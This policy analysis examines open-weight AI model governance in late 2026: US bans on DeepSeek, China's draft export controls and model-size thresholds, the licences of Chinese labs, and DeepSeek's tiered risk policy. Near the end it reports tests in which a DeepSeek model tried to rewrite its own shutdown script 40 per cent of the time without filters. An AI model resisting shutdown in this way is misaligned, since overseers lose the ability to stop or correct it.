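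*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department's reasons included the transfer of data to China and the risk of malware. The concern about data transfer applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app and hosted service. But the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, which could include an American product that runs the weights on an American server.

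Agencies may struggle to find such products, since a supplier could be as quiet about using DeepSeek as Anysphere was about using Kimi. The order doesn't affect private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). It also names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it doesn't stop an agency from using Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

China's commerce ministry called the move discriminatory and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua. The US government has since made it harder for Chinese labs to rent computing power abroad, which limits what they can train but does not stop Americans from downloading their models. When the House committees reported on 20 November, their chairmen were still recommending limits on federal contractors and critical infrastructure rather than a general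 ban.

### Whom a ban on use would bind

A general ban would work mainly through companies that have something to lose. Hugging Face would take Chinese models down from its site, Amazon and Microsoft would stop hosting them, and employers' lawyers would tell engineers to use other models. Most American businesses would probably comply, including those that use the models to defend their systems. Under such a ban, Hugging Face couldn't legally have used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack on its systems, unless the law made an exception for security work.

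A foreign attacker could download the same weights from a Chinese site, get them from another user or keep an old copy. US law is hard to enforce against someone running them on private hardware in a country that won't cooperate. An attacker inside the United States already risks prison for computer crime, so a further penalty for using a prohibited model may not deter them much more.

A ban would inconvenience attackers most when the model is very large. Someone without a rack of servers must rent computing power to run K3, and American cloud companies could refuse to host it. But Alibaba and Huawei also offer systems that can run it, and smaller models need much less equipment. A ban on American use would therefore do little to stop attackers unless foreign cloud companies cooperated. It could do more about data leaks, hidden flaws and dependence on Chinese suppliers, because those are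 risks to the Americans who would obey it.

### How far the summer tested the holdout objection

The releases that followed the June order allow a rough estimate of what a publishing limit would have done, although the order didn't test one. Suppose Anthropic had wanted to publish Fable's weights on 9 June and the government had forbidden it. People would have had K3's weights 48 days later, and one index placed K3 only slightly behind Fable in general ability. K3 beat Fable on only 12 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, so 48 days is a low estimate of the delay.

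The June order was issued because of hacking, and for hacking the delay would probably have been about five months, the same as for Mythos 5, because anyone who removed the refusals from Fable's weights would have had something close to Mythos. The holdout objection would have been fairly strong against a limit meant to keep Fable's general ability from becoming publicly available, but weaker against one meant to give defenders five more months.

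The summer's releases are also weak evidence on whether American restrictions make Chinese labs more likely to publish. Z.ai and Moonshot were already publishing their leading models before June and continued afterwards. An order can hardly make a lab more likely to publish when it already publishes nearly everything. The response of a lab that had been planning to keep a model closed would have been more informative.

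The evidence is somewhat better that the order made open weights more attractive to foreign customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it showed foreign governments and businesses that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Their evidence is mostly announcements by people selling alternatives, and it doesn't show how many customers switched. Still, a company in Brazil or Singapore that lost access to Fable for 19 days had good reason to want at least one capable model that nobody could switch off.

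Interrupting access to hosted models gives foreign customers a reason to want weights. American weights could meet that need as well as Chinese ones if they were good enough, but a publishing limit would remove that option at the frontier and leave customers with mostly Chinese weights to choose from. Each kind of restriction would therefore worsen the other's drawbacks.

A direct test would require a government order stopping an American developer from publishing a frontier model. Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 could have provided that test if the government had blocked it. Researchers could then have measured how long an equivalent Chinese model took to appear and how many of Meta's would-be users chose it.

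## What Chinese state documents say about open release

The Chinese government could stop its labs from publishing weights, but it has never publicly done so. Its policy documents have encouraged open source since 2017, and until October 2026 no published Chinese rule required a lab to seek permission because of how capable a model was. A draft export control now includes capability thresholds, but it would also make it easy to publish a model that exceeds them.

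### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech

China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan listed "open source and openness" as one of four basic principles. Webster notes that the phrase then meant sharing technical advances across sectors, years before capable chatbots existed. Under the same principle, the plan called for civilian and military researchers to share results. The principle is therefore weak evidence that leaders had decided to let companies publish the weights of their most powerful models.

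The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 guide ministries and local governments but are not law. According to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they aim for an adoption rate above 70 per cent for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. They also support shared collections of models, tools and data, encourage universities to give students credit for open-source work, and call for Chinese open-source projects with international influence. Free models serve the goals of adoption and international influence, but the opinions do not require companies to publish their weights or guarantee that they will always be allowed to.

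The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 was the first to mention open source, and it encouraged companies to open their software code. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the current plan, which runs to 2030, continue that support by calling for AI Plus to be carried out in full. They also call for stronger AI governance.

Xi Jinping combined openness and security in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The first of his four views on AI development was about openness and common benefit, and the second was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better measures against "loss of control". Webster traces the pairing to a 2014 formula of Xi's in which development and security depend on each other, and thinks people who quoted only the line on open source misread the speech.

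Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before the speech and published its weights ten days later. Officials evidently didn't see the second half of the speech as a reason to block the release.

### What the safety documents ask of open models

China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. A lab that only posts weights for download isn't offering such a service, so the rules mostly don't apply to open release. But the leading labs also run chatbots, which must comply with the rules.

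The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with open models more directly. TC260, a national standards committee, revised it in 2025 with China's computer emergency response team. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes the revision's new risk categories, proposed principles for grading risks and stronger technical measures throughout a model's life. The framework warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. But the framework is guidance and treats these as risks to manage rather than grounds for a ban.

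Ethics rules from April 2026 apply earlier, while a lab is still developing a model. According to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026), experts must review models that could sway or mobilise the public and highly autonomous decision-making systems. A lab can skip the review if another regulator has already approved the work. A large language model could fall under these rules whether or not its developer plans to publish it. However, a model that was only good at hacking or biology might not need a review, because the rules are triggered by social influence and autonomy.

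### The closed-door talks

In June 2026 Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to news reports that rely on anonymous sources. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the talks, the state planning agency took part, and the companies involved included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

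Reuters reported the talks on 7 July. The limits could cover both closed and open-weight models, according to RANE's (2026) summary of the Reuters report. Officials were also considering making it a national security offence to steal or leak Chinese AI technology, and restricting funding for AI start-ups. Two weeks later the Financial Times described similar consultations, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

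In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that officials had begun preparing new export controls in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said the AI entries kept changing as the industry did, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The consultations therefore almost certainly took place. The evidence that officials considered the most drastic option, keeping the best models in China, still comes from anonymous accounts, and the October draft did not adopt that option.

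### Announcement No. 48

China controls technology exports through a two-part catalogue. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, the first part lists technologies that nobody may export and the second lists restricted technologies. Exporters must apply for a licence to export restricted technology.

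In Announcement No. 48, on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine South Reviews, sets out the detailed entries. The draft restricts the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

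- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same figure as in the withdrawn US rule
- it has at least two trillion weights
- its abilities rank in the global top ten

Other entries depend on a model's training data or its use. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under China's data security law, and restrict exporting those trained on "important data", the class below. Yuyuan Tantian says these entries apply to models of any size.

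Among other possible triggers, an agent would need a licence if it could plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks and complete 90 per cent of them. That is not a very high bar, because if failures were independent, such an agent would complete all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time.

The hacking entries matter most for the American debate, because the reason China gives for them is close to the American reason for limiting publication of weights. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. In answers that Xinhua published the same day, a MOFCOM spokesperson said that such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and could do harm if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained them.

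It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as prohibited technology under the draft. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the draft alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which would be exempt because anyone could already download its weights. But if MOFCOM decided that a stronger successor embodied the prohibited technology, Z.ai couldn't get a licence to publish it. If the draft were read narrowly, to cover only purpose-built attack tools, almost all open releases would be unaffected.

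### How the thresholds apply to particular models

Rong applies the three tests to four Chinese models.

| Model | Weights | Test it meets | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | None, because the weights are public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | None for the published version |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | None, because the weights are public |
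| Ernie 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | Baidu needs a licence to transfer the weights abroad |

*The tests and effects are Rong's reading of the draft.*

A Chinese lab short of chips is likely to cross the size threshold long before the computing one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is as large as K3 and uses 104 billion weights for each token. By the usual formula, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, more than ten times what DeepSeek used for V3. A lab could also deliberately stay under the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

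A model's size is also a poor predictor of how dangerous it is. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion weights, yet Anthropic found it nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing working attacks. Of the three general tests, only the ranking could have flagged GLM-5.3 before publication.

The ranking is the hardest test to apply. Rong counts DeepSeek V4 Pro among the top ten, but indexes disagree, and a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release new ones. A lab would also have to judge its own model's rank before outsiders had tested it. Under MOFCOM's full set of answers, exporters are responsible for deciding whether their technology falls within the interim registration rule. The ministry also promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue. That would be necessary for the fixed thresholds too, since an ordinary model in 2028 may have two trillion weights.

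### Whether a first publication is an export

The exemption covers technology that is already public. Suppose Moonshot finishes a Kimi K4 with three trillion weights and wants to post it on Hugging Face. The weights exceed the size threshold and are unpublished until the upload. Once they are online, the exemption protects everyone who copies or modifies them, but it is hard to say whether Moonshot needs permission for the upload itself.

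The ministry's answers suggest that publishing weights would count as an export. The spokesperson's general test was whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, and uploading a file to an American website fits that description. Stronger evidence is that the spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would get "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures". A lab wouldn't need a licence if publication weren't an export.

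Under automatic licensing in Chinese trade law, officials normally grant a licence to anyone who applies properly and use the applications mainly to monitor trade. The spokesperson said exporters would "basically" be able to export as soon as they reported. On this reading, Moonshot would have to file a form but could expect to publish K4 without delay.

A lab could also publish the weights first on a Chinese site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and then argue that the technology had entered the public domain before anyone took it abroad. MOFCOM would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would make the automatic licence for open-sourcing almost pointless. The first upload would also be hard to call purely domestic, because foreigners can download from ModelScope.

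It is less clear whether the interim registration rule covers open release. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any listed technology or completing an export already under way. The announcement lists three cases: transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and passing ownership or control of it to a foreign entity. MOFCOM can add others by notice. An open licence permits people abroad to use the technology, so it arguably falls under the second case. But exporters must give the recipient, destination country and expected price on the registration form, and a public download has no particular recipient and is free.

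The first reported registrations support the broader reading. Yuyuan Tantian wrote, without naming the models, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then "completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, describes the registration as covering both open release and licensing abroad. If DeepSeek registered V4.1 Flash, which it released that week, it may have done so as a precaution, because a model with only 552 billion weights would have needed an implausible amount of training data to reach 10^26 operations.

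Registration doesn't amount to approval, and neither company is known to have waited for a decision. But Chinese officials now have reason to expect notice before a frontier lab publishes, whereas the US government has no reason to expect it from the developer of an American open-weight model.

The draft treats private transfers more strictly than publication. A Chinese company installing a closed model above a threshold on a Brazilian bank's servers would need an ordinary licence. If it installed the model on its own cloud abroad, it could qualify for an automatic licence. Foreign customers could use the model through an app or programming interface without an export licence. As under the withdrawn US rule, a developer could avoid needing a licence for each customer by publishing the weights, though in China it would apparently have to file something first.

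### What followed the draft

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, while the interim rule was in force. The model is well above the size threshold, so the rule evidently didn't stop a lab from publishing a frontier model.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for the final version. The registration rule applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM proposed its last revision, on battery technology, in January 2025 and adopted it that July. The revision before that took nearly a year, from December 2022 to December 2023. At those speeds, the AI entries would become final between the spring and autumn of 2027.

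The final text could shift the balance without changing the thresholds. If MOFCOM moved open-sourcing from automatic to ordinary licensing, it could decide on each frontier release separately. Officials would already know the companies, which would be familiar with the forms.

### Control over people and companies

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States, partly because they feared the travellers would reveal confidential information. Stanford HAI also mentions reported travel limits on DeepSeek executives. These measures protect what engineers know, which is often more than their companies publish. A government can let a lab publish its weights and still worry about losing the people who could build the next model.

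The Chinese state used its power more publicly in the case of Manus, which built a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, according to Rong. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

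Rong argues that the Manus case pushed Beijing towards formal controls. The registration rule covers deals like this one, in which a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology. Beijing was also willing to reverse the sale after the company had left the country. But Manus was selling exclusive control to an American rival, whereas an open release gives Chinese and foreign companies the same file. The case is therefore good evidence that Beijing can discipline AI companies, but weaker evidence that it objects to publishing weights. Timing also matters more with weights, because officials could unwind the purchase eight months after Meta announced it, but they can't recall a model once its weights are published.

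### Settled support, undecided balance or a gate

Chinese state media present the draft as support for openness with a few safety limits. Yuyuan Tantian emphasises that MOFCOM explained what it wouldn't control in more detail than what it would, and tells companies they can stay calm. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes experts who expect compliant exports to continue. The easy terms for open-sourcing support this view, as does the promise of extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Free models are useful for that diplomacy. However, state media have an obvious reason to reassure foreign customers, and the exemption for existing weights is no concession, because Beijing couldn't withdraw them anyway.

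Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against security. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, since identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach a large audience in China, and running the best models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hacking worries them more, but China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign attackers, and a model adds most to the threat when its user also has expertise and computing power. A demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might lead to a ban, or only to a requirement that labs remove dangerous material from the training data. Webster thinks officials may feel they have time, because American labs will probably encounter new dangers about six months earlier than Chinese labs.

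In August Webster asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in most of the British hacking tests. The officials' limit is therefore probably higher than many people had assumed, at least for hacking. The release could also mean that officials react slowly, or that they wait for an actual attack on Chinese systems.

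The draft can also be read as a way for officials to allow open releases for now while keeping the power to restrict them. ChinaTechNews takes roughly this view, describing a government that wants its AI to spread abroad but also wants to control how it spreads. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who points out that the registration duty began at once but that export control usually doesn't mean an export ban. Rong adds that a list of controlled technology gives China leverage in talks on international AI rules. If so, Beijing might agree to hold back some open releases in return for American concessions, such as looser chip controls.

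The documents best fit the idea of a gate, which is compatible with Webster's view that nobody has decided when to close it. The spokesperson gave the same two aims as Xi in July, in nearly the same words, but put security first and openness second. The change in order may mean little, since the subject was an export control. The procedure matters more, because the draft would give MOFCOM advance notice of each frontier release and a legal category under which to refuse it. Before October, a minister who wanted to stop a release would have had to improvise, probably by telephoning the company.

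Even a small chance that Beijing refuses to allow a release matters for the US debate. With a six-month lag and a 24-month horizon, a one-in-five chance that Beijing blocks the equivalent Chinese model's release for the whole period raises a US limit's average delay from six months to 9.6. Beijing's decision, rather than any American law, would cause the extra 3.6 months, and Washington might get little warning because the decision could be an unpublished refusal to a single company.

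## Whether Chinese openness would survive a Chinese lead

Chinese open releases could also end without any order from Beijing, because a company can decide that its best model is worth more as a paid service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made that choice while they led. No Chinese developer has yet led overall, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still months behind on most tests. The only evidence of what a Chinese company would do with a lead is therefore how these companies have behaved while behind and what they say they will do.

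### Why a follower publishes

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. *Kimi's Tightrope*, an Interconnected newsletter article from the day K3's weights came out, says the first model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot when the first model came out, but K3 reached the front page of the New York Times. Webster says this kind of attention helps Chinese start-ups find investors and recruits.

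Publishing its weights hasn't stopped Moonshot from earning money. It released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and by early March its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Capacity was so short that some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority, and Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out. A lab that can't serve everyone loses little when other companies host its model, and some of those companies' customers would never have sent their data to a Chinese company anyway.

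Open models can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need rented computing power for larger work, according to AI Central. Free models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which Webster thinks might please Chinese leaders who want to respond to the US chip controls.

### What a leader would gain by closing

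A leading lab would have less need for the attention that open releases bring, and a free copy of its best model would undercut its own prices as well as its rivals'. The effect on its revenue depends on how many customers would stay and how many it could serve.

Suppose a lab handles 30 per cent of the paid use of its open model. Other companies host the rest and pay the lab a tenth of their revenue from it, so the lab collects 37 per cent of the total. If the lab closed the model and kept its prices the same, it would have to keep more than 37 per cent of the use to earn more than before. A leading lab probably would, but a follower might not, because its customers could switch to another free model that was nearly as good.

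But if the lab handles only 30 per cent because it lacks the chips to handle more, closing the model would end its hosting fees without increasing its share. It would have to raise prices by almost a quarter to break even. Customers might accept that from a leading lab, but a shortage of chips could still give it a reason to keep publishing. US limits on computing power may therefore make Chinese models weaker and also keep them open for longer.

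If Chinese labs took the lead, their engineers would probably still take pride in publishing, and free models would probably still have diplomatic value to Beijing. Openness would also depend on whether one Chinese lab led or several did. A lab ahead of the Americans but level with a Chinese rival that publishes its weights would still struggle to sell a closed model.

### Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance

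Alibaba sold the strongest Qwen 3.6 model, released in April 2026, only through its programming interface. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba has more infrastructure than the start-ups and wants customers who will buy its other services. Alibaba had already kept its "Max" models closed since the line began in January 2025 and published only smaller ones, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The next model, Qwen3.7-Max, ranked first among Chinese models, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports, and Alibaba kept it closed too.

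In August 2026 Alibaba changed course and published the weights of a Max model for the first time, a version of Qwen3.8-Max with 2.4 trillion weights. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* attributes the change to other Chinese companies' success in winning customers with cheap open models. According to Qwen's model card, the hosted version still has features the open one lacks, such as the ability to process images.

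Alibaba's decisions about publishing weights seem to have followed the strength of its free competitors. Its closed Qwen 3.6 preview was slightly weaker than the open Kimi K2.6, and it is hard to charge for a model when a better one is free. A lab well ahead of every open model wouldn't have this problem. Alibaba published a small Qwen4 model with 35 billion weights in early December, but its decision about the largest Qwen4 will be more informative.

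Baidu has also switched between closed and open models. Its chief executive used to champion closed models, but in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek published R1, the company promised to open Ernie 4.5. It later kept the more powerful Ernie 5.0 closed. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sells its leading Doubao models through its apps and cloud service, and has published smaller models such as Seed-OSS, with 36 billion weights.

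These three companies can reach customers without publishing the weights of their best models, and for most of the period since R1 they have chosen not to publish them. The start-ups that publish everything have fewer chips and fewer customers. If one of them took the lead and could buy enough computing power, its position would be more like ByteDance's. The three companies' behaviour is therefore the best behavioural evidence that a Chinese company in the lead might stop publishing its weights.

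### The terms on Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8

Developers can also publish weights and charge some users. Moonshot has moved towards this. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, that very large products display the model's name (Willison 2026). K3's licence kept that condition and added one for companies that sell access to models.

The licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository on Hugging Face, lets anyone use, alter and sell copies of the model free of charge, subject to those conditions. The new condition applies to a "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that gives outsiders access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial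 purpose. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or hosting companies that it has certified.

The wording covers more than hosting. Amazon sells access to language models, so it would need an agreement even to put K3 inside a shopping assistant, unless it used a certified host. Airbnb doesn't sell such access, so it could run K3 on its own servers without an agreement. But it would apparently have to show "Kimi K3" prominently to its customers, because that condition covers commercial services with over $20 million in monthly revenue.

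The text doesn't set a price or mention a share of revenue, though Interconnected thinks Moonshot will probably get a share. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it.

Alibaba set a similar condition for its 2.4-trillion-weight model, but with a higher threshold. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* says the condition also applies to companies that offer an "AI work assistant".

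| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | Nobody |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 License | Companies selling model access, with revenue over $20 million a year |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | Qwen3.8-Max License | Companies selling model access or AI work assistants, with revenue over $50 million a year |

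MiniMax has also tightened its terms, requiring approval for commercial use, according to crypto.news' *Alibaba introduces Qwen 3.6-Max-Preview as its most advanced AI model yet*. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) fairly describes Alibaba's licence as "a platform play, not a gift". The terms may also make open release last longer, because a lab that collects fees from other hosts gives up less by publishing and so has less reason to close its next model. Alibaba published a flagship only after it had such terms in place.

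Alibaba could struggle to collect the fees while DeepSeek gives its models away. Forkast's *Alibaba Pioneers Revenue Share on Open-Weight Models* points out that the fees could drive away developers who don't think Qwen3.8 is much better than the free alternatives.

### Meta's retreat

Meta is the obvious American comparison because it was the main American publisher of large open-weight models until 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open release in 2024 and said Meta could afford it because selling access to models wasn't its business. In July 2025, when Meta was spending heavily to reach the frontier, he wrote that it would have to be careful about what it published. Meta's first Muse Spark models were closed.

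Meta closed its models after Llama 4 had done badly, when it was further behind than before, so the timing doesn't fit the claim, which people sometimes cite Meta to prove, that companies close their models once they get good. Meta later planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that a major US lab returned to open weights that summer, though its introduction doesn't name the lab. Meta's case shows that a company can reverse its policy twice within about a year, and that a company that is behind won't necessarily be open.

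OpenAI is a better precedent for a company in the lead. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse, then published it. It sold access to GPT-3 the following year without publishing the weights, and it didn't release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025, when its lead had shrunk. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a small sample, and all of them had more access to chips than a leading Chinese company might have.

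### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

In July 2026 a transcript leaked of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the company's investors. Liang said that DeepSeek was likely to keep its most advanced models open and that this was compatible with making money, according to *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. He described computing power as the company's biggest constraint.

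Liang's reasons went beyond marketing. According to the Chinese news site China.com, he accepted that publishing gives away some of the benefits of DeepSeek's work, but thought it made employees prouder and more united and helped the wider field. He wasn't worried that competitors would run DeepSeek's models, since few of them could keep paying for the research to build their own. He also said DeepSeek published the same models it used internally.

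Liang Wenfeng told investors that he wanted a reasonable profit rather than the largest possible one. He gave the example of a model that DeepSeek had priced high because demand was so strong. He said the company then cut the price to a quarter of that level, which pleased the staff (金融界, *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光*, 2026).

These statements deserve some weight. Liang controls the company, so his preferences count for more than those of a manager who answers to shareholders. He also said that profit comes second, which investors don't usually want to hear. But he already had their money when he said it, and he said "likely" rather than making a promise. *딥시크, 외부투자로 몸값 740억달러 껑충…2027년 상하이 IPO 정조준* (송, 2026) reports that by late August DeepSeek was seeking another $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion and aiming to list in Shanghai in 2027. Public shareholders will be harder to persuade that profit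 should come second, particularly if DeepSeek has a model that people can't get anywhere else.

### DeepSeek's rule for its strongest models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on what it would do with a leading model. DeepSeek assesses each unreleased model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns one of three tiers (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026).

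| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Written evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

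The test is separate from general ability, so a model with modest average scores could still be rated L3 for hacking. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that protect the hosted version. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without those filters and 12 per cent with them.

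If DeepSeek took the lead in one of the four areas, its model would be L3 by definition. At that level, the policy makes refusal to publish the default unless the evidence is good enough. Approval for the hosted service doesn't carry over to the weights, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model without publishing its weights. That is a change from July, when Liang said outsiders got the same models as DeepSeek's own staff.

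DeepSeek's risk management policy leaves the company a lot of discretion, because it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. For a leading lab, though, safety and commercial interests might both favour closing the model. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell which reason had led DeepSeek to withhold it.

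The tiers also make DeepSeek's decisions depend partly on American ones. If an American company published a model better at hacking than DeepSeek's next one, DeepSeek's model would fall into L1 for hacking and face fewer obstacles. A US publishing limit would prevent that, so it could make DeepSeek slightly less likely to publish, contrary to what many critics of a limit expect. The effect would be small for now, because the strongest open models DeepSeek must compare its own with are mostly Chinese.

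### How a lead would change Beijing's calculation

Webster considers four dangers and thinks one of them, political dissent, is unlikely to make the Chinese government step in. The other three are hacking, biological or chemical weapons, and something unexpected, such as a model that escapes control. Any of these three could lead to restrictions if officials decided that the risks outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits.

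A Chinese lead would barely affect the argument about dissent, but it would affect the other three. On hacking, Webster sets aside the danger from the US government, which can already use the best American models. If a Chinese model were the best in the world, publishing it would give American intelligence agencies a better tool than they had. Officials in Beijing would then have the same reason to object that Americans have now. Webster also thinks that a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. China would find it harder to deflect blame if no American model could have caused the same damage.

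A Chinese lead would matter most for dangers that nobody has foreseen. As long as American labs are likely to encounter these first, Chinese officials can wait, then block the next Chinese release or order a specific fix. If China led, they would lose that warning, and a dangerous ability might first come to light in a model that a Chinese lab had already published. The draft export controls would at least bring such a model to officials' attention, because they cover any model in the global top ten.

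In July 2026, analysts were warning that a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models caught up, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). Uren, writing for an American audience, also expected the powerful free releases to end. The October draft was milder. It asked labs to register and made permission to publish easy to get. Gradient Flow's middle view has held up well so far. It didn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised businesses to stop assuming that every new one would be released promptly, everywhere and with its weights.

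Those who expect openness to last mostly argue that it is profitable. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says companies can publish weights and still earn money from cloud services, agents and fine-tuning. The Communist Party's newspaper has reasons to reassure foreign users, but Moonshot's revenue supports the claim for a company that is behind its competitors. Neither the newspaper nor Liang explains why a company with a clear lead would give up the larger profits from a closed model.

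A Chinese lab that took the lead would probably release its weights less freely than Chinese labs do now, while they are behind. The other Chinese labs seem less likely to all stop releasing weights at the same time, unless Beijing told them to, because they would still want attention and customers.

### Closure, delay and paid licences

The value of a US limit would depend on how Chinese labs restricted their own releases. The table compares the limit's effect when those labs are six months behind, roughly as they are now, and when they are two months ahead.

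| What Chinese labs do | Six months behind | Two months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, free or under a paid licence | 6 | 0 |
| Publish six months after launch | 12 | 4 |
| Publish nothing comparable | 24 | 24 |

*Months for which a US limit would keep an American model's capability unpublished, over a 24-month horizon, assuming that nobody outside China or the United States publishes an equivalent.*

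If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights altogether, a US limit would be far more effective against criminals, but not in the rivalry with China. If Chinese models led, Chinese labs would have little to learn from American weights, and the US would have no advantage left for a limit to protect.

If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, a US limit would also do more harm to everyone else. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that products built on Chinese weights would keep working but fall behind. Their owners would want new American weights just when US law prohibited publishing them. American open developers would also lose a source of training material. Thinking Machines used output from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning an earlier Inkling model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow their own models' output to be used this way.

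**Delayed or older releases** have already begun on a small scale, with short waits for the weights of K3 and GLM-5.3. If the gaps grew to several months, defenders would have more time to prepare, and a US limit would add to that time. The United States might then not need a ban. American developers would lose few users under a rule that made them wait about as long as Chinese developers, but somebody would have to check that the Chinese delays were real and would continue.

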